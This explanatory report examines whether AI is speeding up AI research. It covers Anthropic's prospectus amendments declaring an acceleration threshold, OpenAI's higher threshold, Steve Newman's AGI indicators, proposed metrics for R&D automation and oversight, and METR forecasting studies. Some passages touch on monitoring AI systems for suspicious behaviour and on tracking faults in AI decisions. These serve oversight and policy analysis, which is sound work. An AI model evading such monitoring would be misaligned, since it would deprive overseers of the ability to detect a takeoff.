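In the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added that this had happened before and that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

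Anthropic did not base the announcement on what it had observed from its current models. Its policy allows this because it applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's overall pace.

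Cotra had already argued, on 6 November, that METR's findings met the threshold. Anthropic's decision to count expected progress makes earlier warnings possible, because a company that waits for a measured doubling will always be late. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

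At this stage, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold. Its lagging indicator requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so a generation of models that took a year in 2024 would have to take about ten weeks. Three months at that rate would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. METR's doubled pace is near Anthropic's threshold but far below OpenAI's.

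OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman AI research scientist, could come earlier, but it measures what an AI can do rather than how fast progress is. The two companies could therefore be moving at the same speed, yet only one would have to announce it.

### Steve Newman's signs, two years on

In early 2025, Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* listed signs anyone could watch to tell a fast path to AGI from a slow one. Newman defined AGI as AI that could replace people, at a reasonable cost, in more than 95% of economic activity. On the fast path, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

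| Sign of a fast path | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving at mathematics and code | Yes |
| The same methods work on tasks without clear right answers | Partly; models still do badly at some judgements about research |
| Agents work for hours in open settings, and people find the results worth the cost | Yes in software, including at the AI companies themselves |
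| Models become hard to trick | Unfinished; companies still buy training environments for this |
| A larger model improves on many fronts at once, preferably by the end of 2025 | Yes, but Claude Mythos Preview came in April 2026 |
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Yes |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters and raises productivity across the economy | Little sign of higher productivity |
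| A breakthrough as big as reasoning models every year, probably including models that keep learning while in use | No clear example |

Some of these signs do little to show which path AI is on, because models also got impressive scores in mathematics and programming in Newman's slow scenario. Other signs distinguish the two scenarios well. In the slow one, agents mostly disappoint for years, investment may fall for a while, and AI never more than doubles the speed of researchers looking for breakthroughs. Agents and spending have far exceeded that scenario, and Kwa's estimate of research uplift at Anthropic was already about 2.5 in the first half of 2026.

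The missing productivity gains are weaker evidence for the slow path than they seem. Newman wrote that slow adoption outside AI development would not be evidence against rapid progress unless it also slowed AI development.

However, Newman's list doesn't distinguish a takeoff from fast progress that companies have paid for. Long-running agents would appear in both cases, and rapid growth in spending on data centres could itself cause faster progress. Newman thought the most important question was how much AI was speeding up AI research, but he doubted that anyone outside the leading companies would be able to see it. Companies have published more than he expected, but METR still could not show the public most of its best evidence.

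### Measurements that would fill the gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose metrics for how much AI research has been automated, how fast AI is progressing, and how well people can oversee the work. Some of the metrics cover more than one of these.

To measure automation, they would combine tests of what AI can do with records of what it does at a company. Time-tracking software, for example, could record how researchers spend their time. At Anthropic, this would show the share of their time that researchers now spend coding, a figure Kwa lacked.

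A company also has records of how it divides its compute. Outsiders could roughly estimate this from public sources, but the company could report it directly, including how much compute it uses to run AI systems that do research.

Tests, staff surveys and randomised trials that compare people with AI would measure progress in safety research separately from progress in capabilities research. Otherwise, two companies could appear to progress equally fast even if safety research kept up with capabilities research at only one of them.

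The oversight metrics include how often AI makes high-stakes decisions and how many faults people later find in its work. Neither number means much alone. A company might let AI make more of these decisions because the AI had become more reliable, but a rise in both numbers would be a serious warning.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence and possibly publish only industry totals. Totals protect secrets but could hide a takeoff at one company. If five companies were moving at the same pace and one doubled its pace, the average would rise by only 20%. Regulators would therefore need to see each company's figures, even if the public did not.

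Cunningham and colleagues need fewer numbers to judge whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. The most important ones still missing are the share of a company's research budget spent on AI labour and how much a better model raises research output. They propose asking research managers what twice the staff or twice the compute would achieve. This survey would be cheap enough for a company to repeat with each new model, and could show, before progress slowed, whether compute was becoming a bottleneck.

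### Whether better data would settle the argument

CSET warned in *When AI Builds AI* that new data might not resolve the disagreement, because each side would interpret it using its own assumptions about how AI research works. If a company reports that AI now does 90% of its research tasks, someone who thinks every project needs all its tasks completed will conclude that the 10% still done by people limits progress to about ten times its old pace, while someone who thinks AI can work around those remaining tasks will conclude that people hardly limit progress at all.

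METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of prediction) about a threefold acceleration. This meant that a two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024.

That would be extreme. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year (fourfold from training compute and threefold from efficiency), it would have to grow about 1,700-fold a year instead. Both groups doubted that chip supply would grow much faster. If training compute still grew only fourfold a year, efficiency would have to grow more than 400-fold.

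The forecasters also said how their forecasts would change if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The median chance of a threefold acceleration rose only from 20% to 20.5% among the experts, but from 8% to 18% among the superforecasters, so this one result would remove most of the disagreement between the groups.

Other evidence would be less informative. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people at research tasks that take a day, since many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the study would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. CSET's warning therefore applies to some kinds of data more than others, and results from long, open-ended projects are among the most useful that companies could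 publish.

The experts and superforecasters agreed about the acceleration but disagreed about its effects. METR also asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability estimates were all above 18%, and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. When told to assume a threefold acceleration, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the gap remained.

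The study had so few participants that it is only suggestive, but their reasons help explain the gap. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. The superforecasters disagreed about whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the most extreme outcomes.
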